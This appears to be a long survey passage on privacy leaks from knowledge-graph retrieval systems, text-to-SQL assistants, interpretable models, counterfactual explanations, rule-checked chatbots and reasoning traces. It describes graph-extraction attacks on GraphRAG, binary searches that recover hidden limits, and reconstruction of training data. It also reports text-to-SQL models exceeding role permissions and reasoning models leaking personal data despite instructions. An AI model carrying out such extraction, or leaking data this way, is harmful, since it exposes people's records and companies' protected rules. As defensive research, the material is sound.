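*Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to recover the entire graph within 1,000 queries. The program records everything it finds and alternates between broad questions, which lead to new areas of the graph, and questions about well-connected entities, which are likely to have more undiscovered relations. It also measures how much of each reply is new and changes its approach when the replies become repetitive. A language model then removes entities and relations that the replies don't support.

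| System and subject | Entities recovered | Relations recovered | Share of reported relations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, medicine | 87% | 80% | 61% |
| GraphRAG, agriculture | 85% | 84% | 77% |
| LightRAG, medicine | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| LightRAG, agriculture | 88% | 87% | 97% |

The medical graph was built from clinical guidelines, so leaking it would not reveal anyone's diagnosis. The risk was that a competitor could copy the graph and reuse the work that went into curating it.

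*GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on hospital records with the names removed and on Freebase, a general knowledge graph. The attacker starts from one entity, asks for its neighbours, then for their neighbours, and so on. Gu and colleagues cut the original graphs into smaller ones, many built around a single patient. The attack recovered 92 percent of the entities in hospital graphs of 100 to 500 entities, but 64 percent in those of more than 5,000. Results for Freebase were similar. Gu and colleagues attribute the decline to early mistakes that misdirect later questions, and to entities with more neighbours than fit in the model's prompt.

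### Defences for graph systems

Simple defences had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that instructions to avoid sensitive content or raw data barely reduced the leak. An instruction that specifically prohibited revealing entities, relations or their connections worked better in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where the model refused nearly all of the earlier attacks that asked for the graph directly. A less direct attack still recovered relations, including their types, with an F1 score of up to .83.

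Liu and colleagues also tried retrieving only material that closely matched the question. This reduced the leak, but at the strictest setting the system retrieved almost nothing for most questions, so the model answered from its general knowledge. Summarising the retrieved material before the model saw it helped against attackers who wanted any data they could get. It sometimes increased the leak when the attacker wanted something specific, because a good summary keeps whatever the question asks about.

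Gu and colleagues shortened the assistant's answers from 200 to 100 tokens, or word fragments. The attacker then recovered noticeably less of the large graphs, but small graphs still fit into the short answers. Shorter answers also give honest users less information, and an attacker can ask the assistant to continue. Gu and colleagues suggest watching for sequences of questions that move systematically from neighbour to neighbour in the graph. The system would then have to check each question against earlier ones, like the censors that log each user's earlier answers.

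Song and colleagues designed two defences that make relations harder to extract accurately by interfering with how the retrieved records identify and label them. Both greatly reduced the leak while largely preserving the quality of ordinary answers. Even with several defences combined, the attack reached an F1 score of .15 on one model.

### What a leaked schema is worth

Klisura and Rios argue that an attacker who knows the schema can write more precise SQL injections, which are inputs that trick a program into running the attacker's own database commands. Without the schema, the attacker has to guess the names of tables and columns. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of systems that let people query databases in ordinary language, describes injection attacks meant to reveal the database's structure as well as personal data. It adds that there has been relatively little research on malicious users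 of these systems.

A common reply is that security shouldn't depend on a secret schema. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Database permissions can work the same way. If the database itself checks every query against the user's permissions, a student who learns that a "grades" table exists still can't read it. Employees leave, documentation circulates and many names are easy to guess, so a company should assume that outsiders will eventually learn much of its schema.

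This is a good argument for enforcing permissions, but a leaked schema can still do harm, because permissions can have gaps and a schema helps an attacker find them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked. If the user knows that both columns exist, they can estimate the salaries without breaking a rule.

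Table and column names can also be sensitive in themselves. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on protecting database assistants, describes an attacker who queries a "disability" column for one student after another to find those with an entry, all of whom have a disability. Permissions can block those queries, but the column name alone reveals that the school keeps such records. Klisura and Rios add that a schema may reveal a company's projects and how it collects data. For example, investors who saw the table name "merger_candidates" could infer that the company was considering a merger, even if they couldn't open the table.

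The company that hosts the language model may also see these names. *MaskSQL* (2025) describes a program that replaces sensitive table names, column names and values with abstract symbols before sending a question to a remote model. The real names must be restored before the database can run the query, so masking hides them from the model's host but not from a user who sees the finished query.

A knowledge graph's structure may be worth more than any single fact in it. Song and colleagues point out that a company's choice of entities and relations reflects how it understands its business, and that a competitor can load a stolen graph directly into its own software. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't help here, because the structure is what the company wants to protect.

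### Restricting the schema or hiding the query

Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the current user may see. A model that has never seen the name "merger_candidates" is unlikely to mention it. This requires the company to maintain accurate permissions and a separate description of the schema for each role. However, they note that developers increasingly include the whole schema because this can make the queries more accurate.

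Fei and colleagues tested how the model performs when it is given only part of the schema. They used a language model to generate plausible job roles for the databases in three benchmarks, including Spider and BIRD, and human experts reviewed the results. The text-to-SQL model received a question, a role and that role's permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. They counted a violation if the model wrote a query that exceeded the role's permissions, or wrote any query for a question it should have refused.

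Every model violated the permissions in some cases when given the full schema. On BIRD, the violation rate was 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 percent for GPT-5 and about 66 percent for several small open models. Fei and colleagues then tested five models with both the full schema and one limited to what the role could access. The counts below are averages per run of about 1,530 questions.

| Model | Violations, full schema | Violations, restricted schema | Unauthorised but correct queries, full schema | Unauthorised but correct queries, restricted schema |
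|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 27% | 43 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 29% | 155 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 50% | 40% | 329 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56% | 43% | 300 | 30 |
| Snowflake R1 7B | 65% | 55% | 494 | 26 |

The last two columns count the most dangerous queries, which would have returned the right answer to someone not entitled to it. Restricting the schema made these rarer for every model, and much rarer for four of the five. But GPT-5-mini's overall violation rate doubled. In most of its violations under the restricted schema, it had no access to the relevant data and used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused.

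GPT-5-mini also named real columns outside the role's permissions 144 times per run, compared with 69 times when it could see the full schema. It may have guessed obvious names or remembered them from training, since BIRD is public. A user who sees such a guess in a query doesn't know whether the column exists, but can find out from the error message if the database replies "permission denied" for real columns and "no such column" for invented ones.

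Fei and colleagues conclude that neither a list of permissions in the prompt nor a restricted schema can replace checks by the database itself. The database can block a forbidden query with certainty, but it can't check whether a permitted query answers the user's question.

Alternatively, the system can show the full schema to the model but hide the query from the user. This keeps most table names off the screen, although column headings in the results and the wording of the answers can still reveal some of them. However, users can then no longer check the query. In tests that Fei and colleagues ran without access limits, the most accurate of 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered only 54 percent of the BIRD questions correctly. Newer models may do better, but a wrong query can produce an answer that looks correct.

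Showing the query is even more useful when the schema is restricted. In another example from Fei and colleagues, a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee, but is not allowed to see which department each employee belongs to. A model given only the sales table might group the sales by region instead. The analyst would notice this in the displayed query, but might otherwise mistake the regional figures for the answer. There is also less reason to hide the query, because apart from the model's guesses, it contains only names the analyst is allowed to see.

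## Decision trees and rule lists that expose their training data

In the systems described so far, people wrote the rules. A lender can also have a program learn rules from the records of past borrowers. Publishing those rules to explain the lender's decisions reveals something about the borrowers, even though the rules contain no names.

A decision tree arranges learned rules as a series of tests. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Suppose a program learns this tree from 100 borrowers:

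```
Missed a payment before?
  no:  Debt ratio above 0.35?
         no:  lend     (48 repaid, 2 defaulted)
         yes: lend     (17 repaid, 8 defaulted)
  yes: Self-employed?
         no:  refuse   (6 repaid, 15 defaulted)
         yes: refuse   (0 repaid, 4 defaulted)
```

The numbers in brackets are leaf counts, which show how many training records of each kind reached the leaf. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, provides them by default. Honest readers can use the second leaf's counts to estimate the risk of default at 8 in 25, and an auditor can see from the last leaf's counts that its prediction rests on only four people.

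A reader who knows that Carla is one of the 100 borrowers, that she is self-employed and that she once missed a payment can work out that she defaulted, because she must be in the last leaf, where everyone did. A larger leaf of 40 borrowers wouldn't protect her if all of them had defaulted. The counts can also show that someone was not among the 100, such as a self-employed borrower who missed a payment but repaid the loan.

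Attacks on learned rules differ in how much they recover:

- **Exact recovery.** Only one set of records fits the published model, so the reader obtains the training data itself.
- **Probable recovery.** Several sets fit, and the reader picks the likeliest without knowing which details are wrong.
- **Membership inference.** The reader already has a person's details and learns only whether that person was in the data. This can still do harm, for example if everyone in the data was a patient at an addiction clinic.

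### Counting the unknown bits

*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a published model reveals about its training data. It builds on a 2012 method for single decision trees by Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin. The measure uses entropy, which the advertiser also used to calculate how much detail it lost by using broader labels.

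Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers and 10 yes/no attributes for each. A reader who knows only this faces 1,000 unknown values, or 1,000 bits if yes and no are equally likely and no attribute helps to predict another. The lender then publishes a tree that tests three different attributes on every path and prints the number of borrowers in each leaf. Every borrower in a leaf must have the three values that lead there, so seven attributes per borrower remain unknown, or 100 × 7 = 700 bits.

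The general formula for a tree gives the same result. If C_j is the number of training records in leaf j, and N_j is the number of attribute combinations that lead to it, the remaining uncertainty is

H = Σ_j C_j · log₂ N_j.

Here N_j is 2⁷ = 128 for every leaf, so each record contributes 7 bits. The leaf counts add up to 100, so the total is 700 bits however the borrowers are distributed across the leaves. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues divide this by the original 1,000 bits to get a score of 0.7. A score of 1 means the model reveals nothing, and 0 means it reveals every record.

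Real attributes are rarely both evenly split and independent. If 90 percent of borrowers have a bank account, that attribute holds only 0.47 bits per borrower, and a retired borrower is probably not under 30. A reader who knows such patterns has less than 1,000 bits of uncertainty before seeing the model and less than 700 afterward.

The 700-bit figure also applies to rows without names. Suppose the reader has a list of the 100 borrowers' names but knows nothing else about them, and the tree has eight leaves with 12 or 13 people in each. There are about 2²⁷⁹ ways to assign the names to leaves, which adds about 279 bits of uncertainty, so about 979 of the 1,000 bits remain unknown. The tree therefore reveals a lot about the table but very little about any named person, unless the reader knows enough about that person to find their leaf, as with Carla.

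A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. The order of the rules reveals more than the rules do separately. This example has the same structure as one in the paper, with three yes/no attributes and five borrowers:

1. If the applicant owns a home and has savings, lend (2 people).
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse (2 people).
3. Otherwise, lend (1 person).

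The first two people own homes and have savings, so only their payment history is unknown, at 1 bit each. The next two have missed a payment. They also failed the first rule, so they can't have both a home and savings. That leaves three combinations of the two, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. The last person hasn't missed a payment and has the same three possible combinations. About 6.75 of the original 15 bits remain. A reader who ignored the order of the rules would be left with 9 bits. The clinic's receptionist used the same reasoning to infer from a trace ending in R2 that R1 had failed.

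### Better models can leak less

Most programs that learn trees are greedy, meaning that they choose the test that looks best at each step and never revise that choice. An optimal algorithm finds the most accurate model of a permitted size, which takes much longer. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues compared the two approaches for both trees and rule lists. They used the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records and the COMPAS dataset of criminal offenders in Florida. They trained models of many sizes on random samples of 80 percent of the records and calculated how much uncertainty each model left about its training data.

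Optimal models revealed more about their training data than greedy models of the same size, but they were also much more accurate. When the two kinds were equally accurate, the optimal models always revealed less. Greedy programs often include tests that a better tree wouldn't need, and each unnecessary test reveals something about the people it sorts. A lender that has to publish its model can therefore reduce the leak without losing accuracy by using an optimal model, if it can do the extra computation. The comparison uses accuracy on the training data, and it measures the leak with a theoretical score that doesn't show how many real records an attacker would recover.

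Averages also hide large differences in exposure between people. In one set of optimal rule lists for the Adult data, more than 95 percent of the uncertainty about the least exposed records remained, compared with less than 60 percent for the most exposed. A rule list reveals more about a person whose record passes through many tests than about one whose record matches the first rule. The paper leaves open whether some groups are more exposed than others.

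### Reconstructing records from a forest

A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each trained with some randomness. Combining what the trees reveal is difficult. One tree might show that 25 of 100 borrowers missed a payment, and another that 30 are self-employed, but neither shows how many are in both groups. A third tree that tests both attributes on one path can reveal that number, and with enough trees there may be only one set of records that fits all the counts.

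*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa et al., 2024) reconstructs a forest's training data with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying many conditions at once. The solver fills in a table of unknown records so that every record follows a valid path through each tree and every leaf gets the right count. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, but the solver often finished within minutes.

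The experiments tested the attack on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan, with 15 to 22 yes/no attributes per person. Each forest had between 1 and 100 trees and was trained on 100 randomly chosen records. Each reconstructed record was paired with a real one so that the total difference was as small as possible, and the error was the share of attributes that were wrong.

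The result depended on whether the forest used bagging, which is often the default. Without bagging, every tree learns from all 100 records, and the solver recovered those records exactly from the deepest forests on all three datasets. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver took between 100 and 200 seconds on average.

With bagging, the program draws 100 records at random for each tree and may draw the same one more than once. On average, each tree leaves out about 37 of the 100 people and counts some others two or more times. The attacker doesn't know who was left out or repeated, so many different datasets fit, and the solver looks for the most likely one. The recovered data is therefore probable rather than certain, despite the paper's title. The solver still recovered most of the data, but the error stopped falling as the forests grew. For the largest forests trained on the credit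 card data, it found no fitting dataset within five hours in four of five runs, and the average errors exclude such failures.

Exact recovery also depends on how detailed the original data were. For numbers such as income, the attack recovers only the interval between two of the forest's thresholds. If the trees test for incomes above $3,000 and above $4,000, the attack recovers an income of $3,450 as "between $3,000 and $4,000".

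Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that the attack becomes stronger when an organisation releases several models trained on the same data, because each model adds conditions that the records must satisfy. It also becomes stronger when the public knows that a model had to meet a particular fairness requirement. A lender that publishes an updated tree every year, or promises equal approval rates for men and women, may therefore reveal more than if it published a single tree and made no such promise.

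### Adding noise to the counts

The simplest defence is to publish the tests and predictions without the counts. This makes reconstruction harder, but auditors often need the counts, and a forest can't average the trees' estimated probabilities without them. Publishers can also add random noise to the counts before releasing them.

Differential privacy sets a limit on how much one person's record can affect what the program publishes. A randomised learning program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

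P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, adding or removing Carla's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. The limit rises to about 148 with ε = 5 and about 22,000 with ε = 10, so ε = 10 guarantees very little protection.

Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) adapted the forest attack to noisy counts in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*. Their solver looks for the records and noise values that most plausibly produced the published counts. They again trained the forests on 100 records, this time without bagging. The table shows the share of COMPAS attributes that the attack got wrong, using trees with up to five tests per path. Random guessing got 21 percent wrong.

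| ε | 5 trees | 10 trees | 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 25% |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 9% |

Each record had 15 attributes, so an error of 7 percent means about one wrong attribute per person, compared with three for random guessing. Adding more trees can make the attack less successful because the trees share one privacy budget, so each count needs more noise.

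According to the paper's abstract, the only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a program that always gives the same answer. In the detailed results, however, a few forests, typically with one tree or with 30, resisted the attack and still made useful predictions. With only 100 records, noise distorts the counts more than it would in a larger dataset, so the trade-off between privacy and accuracy may be less severe for a lender with many customers.

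*Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (Ly, Ferry and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that adds less noise when learning rule lists. The program builds the list greedily. At each position, it scores every candidate rule by how well the rule separates the two classes, adds noise to the scores and picks the rule with the best noisy score. It also adds noise to the counts that determine each rule's prediction.

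The amount of noise depends on how far one record could change a score. In the worst case, when only one record is left to classify, adding another can change the score by 0.5. Earlier methods always add enough noise for that case. With n records left, the largest possible change is 2n/(n + 1)², or about 0.002 for n = 1,000. The program can't use this smaller figure directly, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could itself reveal something. Ly and colleagues instead use a "smooth" upper limit that changes only slightly when one record is added or removed. The drawback is that the privacy guarantee of their main version has a very small probability of failing.

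The counts still become less precise. With a maximum of five rules, the program divides its privacy budget into 14 parts, so each published count is off by an average of about 14 people at ε = 1 and 1.4 at ε = 10.

The next table shows measured accuracy on new records at ε = 10, averaged over 100 runs. The last two columns estimate how often the best possible attacker could tell whether a person was in the training data, where 50 percent is no better than chance.

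| Dataset | Records | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | Membership, ordinary | Membership, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | 66.0% | 65.8% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

The loss of accuracy was small for the two larger datasets, and for Adult it stayed below half a percentage point even at ε = 1. German Credit lost 2.8 points, and its private rule list was less accurate than a program that approved every applicant would have been, because about 70 percent of the applicants are good risks.

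The ordinary rule lists already revealed little about membership, because five rules sort people into very few groups, so differential privacy had little to improve by this measure. The measure doesn't cover reconstruction, though, and a short rule list can reveal people's attributes even if it barely reveals who is in the data. At ε = 10, a leaf or rule that matched 40 defaulters and nobody else would look almost the same after the noise was added.

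### When the similar case is a real person

A lender that keeps its model secret can still expose a customer if it explains decisions by example. A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant a case that would have led to a different decision. The program can invent this case or take it from the training data. If it uses a real record, the applicant sees another person's data. *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* calls real records "native" counterfactuals and notes that they are faster to find and more realistic. The contrastive loan explanation that included Charlie's debt and credit score had the same weakness.

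Suppose a refused applicant learns that the lender accepted a 43-year-old dentist from the same village with an income of $5,200 and two missed payments. The explanation omits the dentist's name, but the village has only one dentist of that age, so the applicant can recover her exact record, including her income and missed payments, without a solver. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*.

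The dentist's age, occupation and village are quasi-identifiers, which can identify her in combination but not individually. *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space* (2014) describes the best-known case, in which Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in published health records by comparing them with a voter list.

The usual remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every released record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. The lender could describe the dentist as "a health professional aged 40 to 49 in this county" if at least k people in its data fit that description. Goethals and colleagues find that making only the explanations k-anonymous gives better explanations than making the whole dataset k-anonymous.

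Broader descriptions can, however, make the advice wrong. If the lender accepts only people over 42, "aged 40 to 49" includes some people it would refuse. Goethals and colleagues introduce a measure called pureness to assess whether a k-anonymous explanation is still valid. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested groups of only two and found that, in most cases, this grouping protected sensitive attributes better but made the explanations much less valid. The two studies' findings are compatible because the first compared two ways of anonymising, while the second compared anonymised explanations with the originals.

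K-anonymity also fails when everyone in the group has the same sensitive value, as in Carla's leaf. If all the health professionals who fit the description have missed payments, a reader can tell that the dentist among them has too, without knowing which record is the dentist's.

Invented counterfactuals do not show anyone's record, but they may still reveal who was in the data, because the program that generates them learned what a plausible case looks like from real people's records. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tests this by applying attacks designed for synthetic data to several programs that generate counterfactuals.

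An invented case can also reveal the lender's rule. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2026 result by Otto and colleagues on linear classifiers, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. If the program returns the nearest acceptable case by straight-line distance, one explanation is enough to recover all the weights. The shortest path to the boundary is at right angles to it, so the direction of the suggested change gives the relative weights and the end point gives the threshold. With some other measures of distance, an attacker needs one more explanation than there are attributes. Rounding the suggested figures would make the calculation less exact, but the program would sometimes tell an applicant to save slightly too little.

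## Language-model assistants checked by logical rules

Lenders that write their own rules may use a chatbot to explain them to customers. A language model can state a rule wrongly, so Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a formal version of the rules. The service is part of Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building applications on language models, and became generally available in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS, 2025). AWS recommends it for regulated industries such as healthcare and finance, and for chatbots that answer customers' questions about eligibility (*What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS).

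Each check produces a record of the facts and rules behind a verdict, much like Ann's trace at the clinic. The record goes to the developer's program, which may pass parts of it to a language model the customer is talking to.

### From a company document to a verdict

The developer uploads a document, such as a lending manual. The service extracts a policy from it, which consists of formal rules and a list of variables. The variables are the policy's schema, and each has a name, a type and a description in plain English. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as an example:

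```
(=> (> loanAmount 500000) requiresCosigner)
```

It means that a loan above 500,000 requires a co-signer. Suppose a customer asks about a loan of 600,000 and the chatbot replies that no co-signer is necessary. The check has two stages:

1. Several language models independently translate the conversation into logic. Here the premise is loanAmount = 600000 and the claim is requiresCosigner = false. The share of models that agree on a translation becomes its confidence score.
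2. A solver, like the one that reconstructed training data from random forests, looks for values that satisfy the premises, the claim and the rules together.

The verdict depends on whether the claim can be true, and whether it can be false, given the premises and rules. Here the claim can only be false, so the verdict is INVALID. If the chatbot had said that the loan needs a co-signer, the claim could only be true and the verdict would be VALID. If the customer had not mentioned an amount, the claim could be true or false and the verdict would be SATISFIABLE.

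AWS describes the second stage as mathematically sound but warns that the first may contain errors. A verdict covers only what the variables can express. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check may find this claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

### What a finding contains

AWS calls each result a finding. There are seven types.

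| Finding | Meaning | Rules and scenarios it contains |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the claim | Supporting rules; a scenario in which the claim is true |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules | Contradicting rules |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim is true under some conditions and false under others | One scenario of each kind |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Contradicting rules |
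| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagreed about the translation | Up to two competing translations, and up to two scenarios that show how they differ |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text exceeded the service's capacity | None |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The models could not translate some or all of the text | None |

The first four types also include the translated premises and claims, the confidence score and references to any text that the models could not translate.

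Findings refer to rules without including their text. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningRule* lists two parts for each reference, a 12-character identifier and the address of the policy version that contains the rule. The address includes the number of the AWS account that owns the policy. Someone who sees only the finding can tell that a rule contradicted the chatbot and can recognise that rule if it appears again, but can't read its text.

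The scenarios reveal more, because each assigns values to the policy's variables and so shows some of the schema. Another of AWS's rules grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. If an employee says only that they work full-time, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible, the finding is SATISFIABLE. The scenario in which the claim is false might set tenureMonths to 6. A reader would learn that length of service matters and that six months is not enough to guarantee eligibility. The scenario doesn't have to show the 12-month limit, because the solver can pick any values that fit.

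AWS advises developers to log the supporting rules and the scenario of every VALID finding as proof for auditors. When a finding is INVALID, AWS suggests passing the contradicting rules and the incorrect claims to the language model so that it can write a corrected answer.

### Where the text of a rule can reach a customer

The checks report problems but do not block anything. In AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the developer's program handles the next step. It can send the answer, have the model rewrite it, ask the customer a question or give a standard reply.

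The model's prompt may contain the rules, because a chatbot that explains a lending manual usually needs the manual, or extracts from it, to answer. A customer might then learn a rule just by asking for it. The check doesn't prevent this, since an accurate statement of the rule is valid.

Rewriting an answer brings the rules' text back into the prompt. AWS's template for the rewriting prompt contains the original answer, the premises, the claims and the contradicting rules. A model can't correct an answer using only a rule's 12-character identifier, so the program has to supply the rule's content from elsewhere. AWS tells developers to give the model either the source document or the full policy, which they can export with a separate command. Its sample chatbot uses the policy, although AWS expects most finished products to use the source document. The corrected answer might be "Loans above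 500,000 need a co-signer", which reveals the exact limit to a customer who asked only about 600,000.

Clarifying questions can also reveal rules. In AWS's sample code, a model receives both scenarios from a SATISFIABLE finding and writes one to three questions for the customer. Asking "Do you want to borrow more than 500,000?" would reveal the limit, while asking "How much do you want to borrow?" would not. To protect the limit, a developer could give the model the names of the missing variables without their values.

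Two of AWS's APIs return the findings in the same response as the model's answer, so a developer who forwards the whole response to the customer's browser also sends the variable names and scenarios.

Many policies contain nothing secret. Employees should know the rules on parental leave, and a lender gains little by hiding when it wants a co-signer. But an insurer might not want customers to know how large a claim must be before it checks for fraud. It could keep that rule out of every prompt and write a fixed reply for each type of finding, but the answers would be less helpful.

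### Finding a limit in 20 questions

Keeping a rule's text secret doesn't necessarily protect the number in it. The following calculation illustrates this with AWS's loan rule, but does not come from AWS.

Suppose a customer knows that loans above some limit T require a co-signer, and that T is a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, so there are 2²⁰ possible limits. The customer repeatedly asks whether a loan of N requires a co-signer, and the chatbot always answers correctly with "yes" or "no". "Yes" means that T is less than N, and "no" means that T is at least N. If the customer always picks N from the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the number of possible limits.

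| Question | N | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | yes | 0 to 524,287 |
| 2 | 262,144 | no | 262,144 to 524,287 |
| 3 | 393,216 | no | 393,216 to 524,287 |
| 4 | 458,752 | no | 458,752 to 524,287 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 500,002 | yes | 500,000 to 500,001 |
| 20 | 500,001 | yes | 500,000 |

Finding one limit among n possible values takes log₂ n questions, rounded up. Real limits tend to be round numbers, which shortens the search. If the customer assumes that T is a multiple of 10,000, only 105 values are possible and seven questions are enough.

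The search also works on the verdicts. AWS's rule requires a co-signer for larger loans but doesn't exempt smaller ones. The claim that a loan of N needs a co-signer is therefore VALID when N is above the limit and SATISFIABLE, not INVALID, when N is at or below it. The customer only has to distinguish VALID from the other verdicts. In practice, customers see the chatbot's reply and not the verdict, so the search works only if the replies differ in the two cases.

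The check makes the chatbot more accurate, which makes the customer's search for the limit more reliable. An unchecked model may well make mistakes close to the limit, and one wrong answer sends the customer to the wrong half of the range. Translation errors could still mislead the customer, who would then have to repeat some questions.

The lender could restrict the number of questions, or watch for a series of amounts that closes in on one value. It could also decide only on real applications, not hypothetical loans, so that each step of the search would require a new application. That would frustrate honest customers who want to know where they stand before they apply. But if the chatbot correctly answers every question about loan amounts, customers can always work out the limit, just as the clinic's "allowed" always reveals that a patient is not pregnant.

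### Rules for an agent's tools

AWS also applies formal rules to agents, programs in which a language model can act by calling tools, such as one that issues refunds. AgentCore Policy, which checks these calls, became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access control that AWS created. They can also describe a rule in plain English and have a language model translate it. This is a shortened version of an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*:

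```
permit(principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
       context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The rule allows only John to process refunds, and only below $500, so its text contains an employee's name and a business limit. AWS describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule excludes a refund of exactly $500.

A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the rules. It allows a call only if a "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the rules belong outside the agent because nobody can guarantee what a language model will do. Keeping them outside also protects their text, because the gateway can enforce the refund rule without putting it in the model's prompt. The rewriting method for chatbots, by contrast,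 depends on giving the model the rules.

When the gateway refuses a call, the agent receives an error message such as "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", with a note that no policy applies to the request (AWS, *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*). The wording during the December 2025 preview was slightly different but no more informative (Jinno, 2025, *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*). The message reveals that no permission covered the call, but not John's name or the $500 limit. However, an agent that tries to refund $600 for John can't tell whether the amount or the person was the problem, so it may retry pointlessly or give the customer a wrong reason.

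An agent could still find the limit by a binary search over refund amounts, which would take ten calls if there were 1,024 possible whole-dollar limits. But every permitted call would pay out a real refund, whereas hypothetical questions to a loan chatbot pay out nothing. The gateway also logs every decision, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains.

The gateway also hides forbidden tools. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway evaluates the rules using the information it already has, such as the user's identity, but without specifying the tools' inputs. It then omits any tool that the rules would forbid for every possible input. John's agent is shown the refund tool because the rules allow him some refunds, but a colleague's agent is not. AWS hides these tools to reduce forbidden attempts, since a model can't try to use a tool that it hasn't been shown.

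John and his colleague can learn a little about the rules by comparing their lists, which show that access to refunds depends on the user. The filter also covers only tools. The gateway always lets agents read its prompts and documents, so a document that mentions the refund tool would reveal to the colleague's agent that the tool exists. A model might also guess the tool's name, as text-to-SQL models did with columns missing from their schema.

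### Personal data in a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often store this text, and some products display it. The text resembles an explanation trace, but the model generates it freely and can copy anything from its prompt into it.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested 13 models as personal assistants. For their main test, they invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions. The models had to decide whether to share a given detail in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant. The researchers told them to write placeholders such as "<age>" in their reasoning instead of the actual values. The eight reasoning models still used actual values in 19 to 78 percent of their reasoning texts. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5 percent of cases, and the other seven did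 so in about 1 percent or fewer.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning texts that contained personal data also rose, by about 12 points.

Later studies found a similar pattern. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented records about several people and told them to disclose each record only to its owner. In the four model families that write out their reasoning, 3 to 49 percent of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching reasoning on for Qwen3 8B reduced the share of answers that leaked from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both.

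*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' replies with and without written reasoning, using 11 types of personal data, from names to credit card numbers. The average leak rate was 52.3 percent without reasoning and 86.3 percent with it, but the requests were also worded differently in the two conditions, which may account for part of the increase. The data supposedly belonged to the user who asked for it, so a leak would tell that user nothing new, but it could expose the data to other people who can read the stored text.

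A company can hide a model's reasoning from users, but users can sometimes extract it. Models also include it in their answers by accident. The reasoning models that Green and colleagues tested repeated some of it in about 5.6 percent of their answers.

### Training models to reason more discreetly

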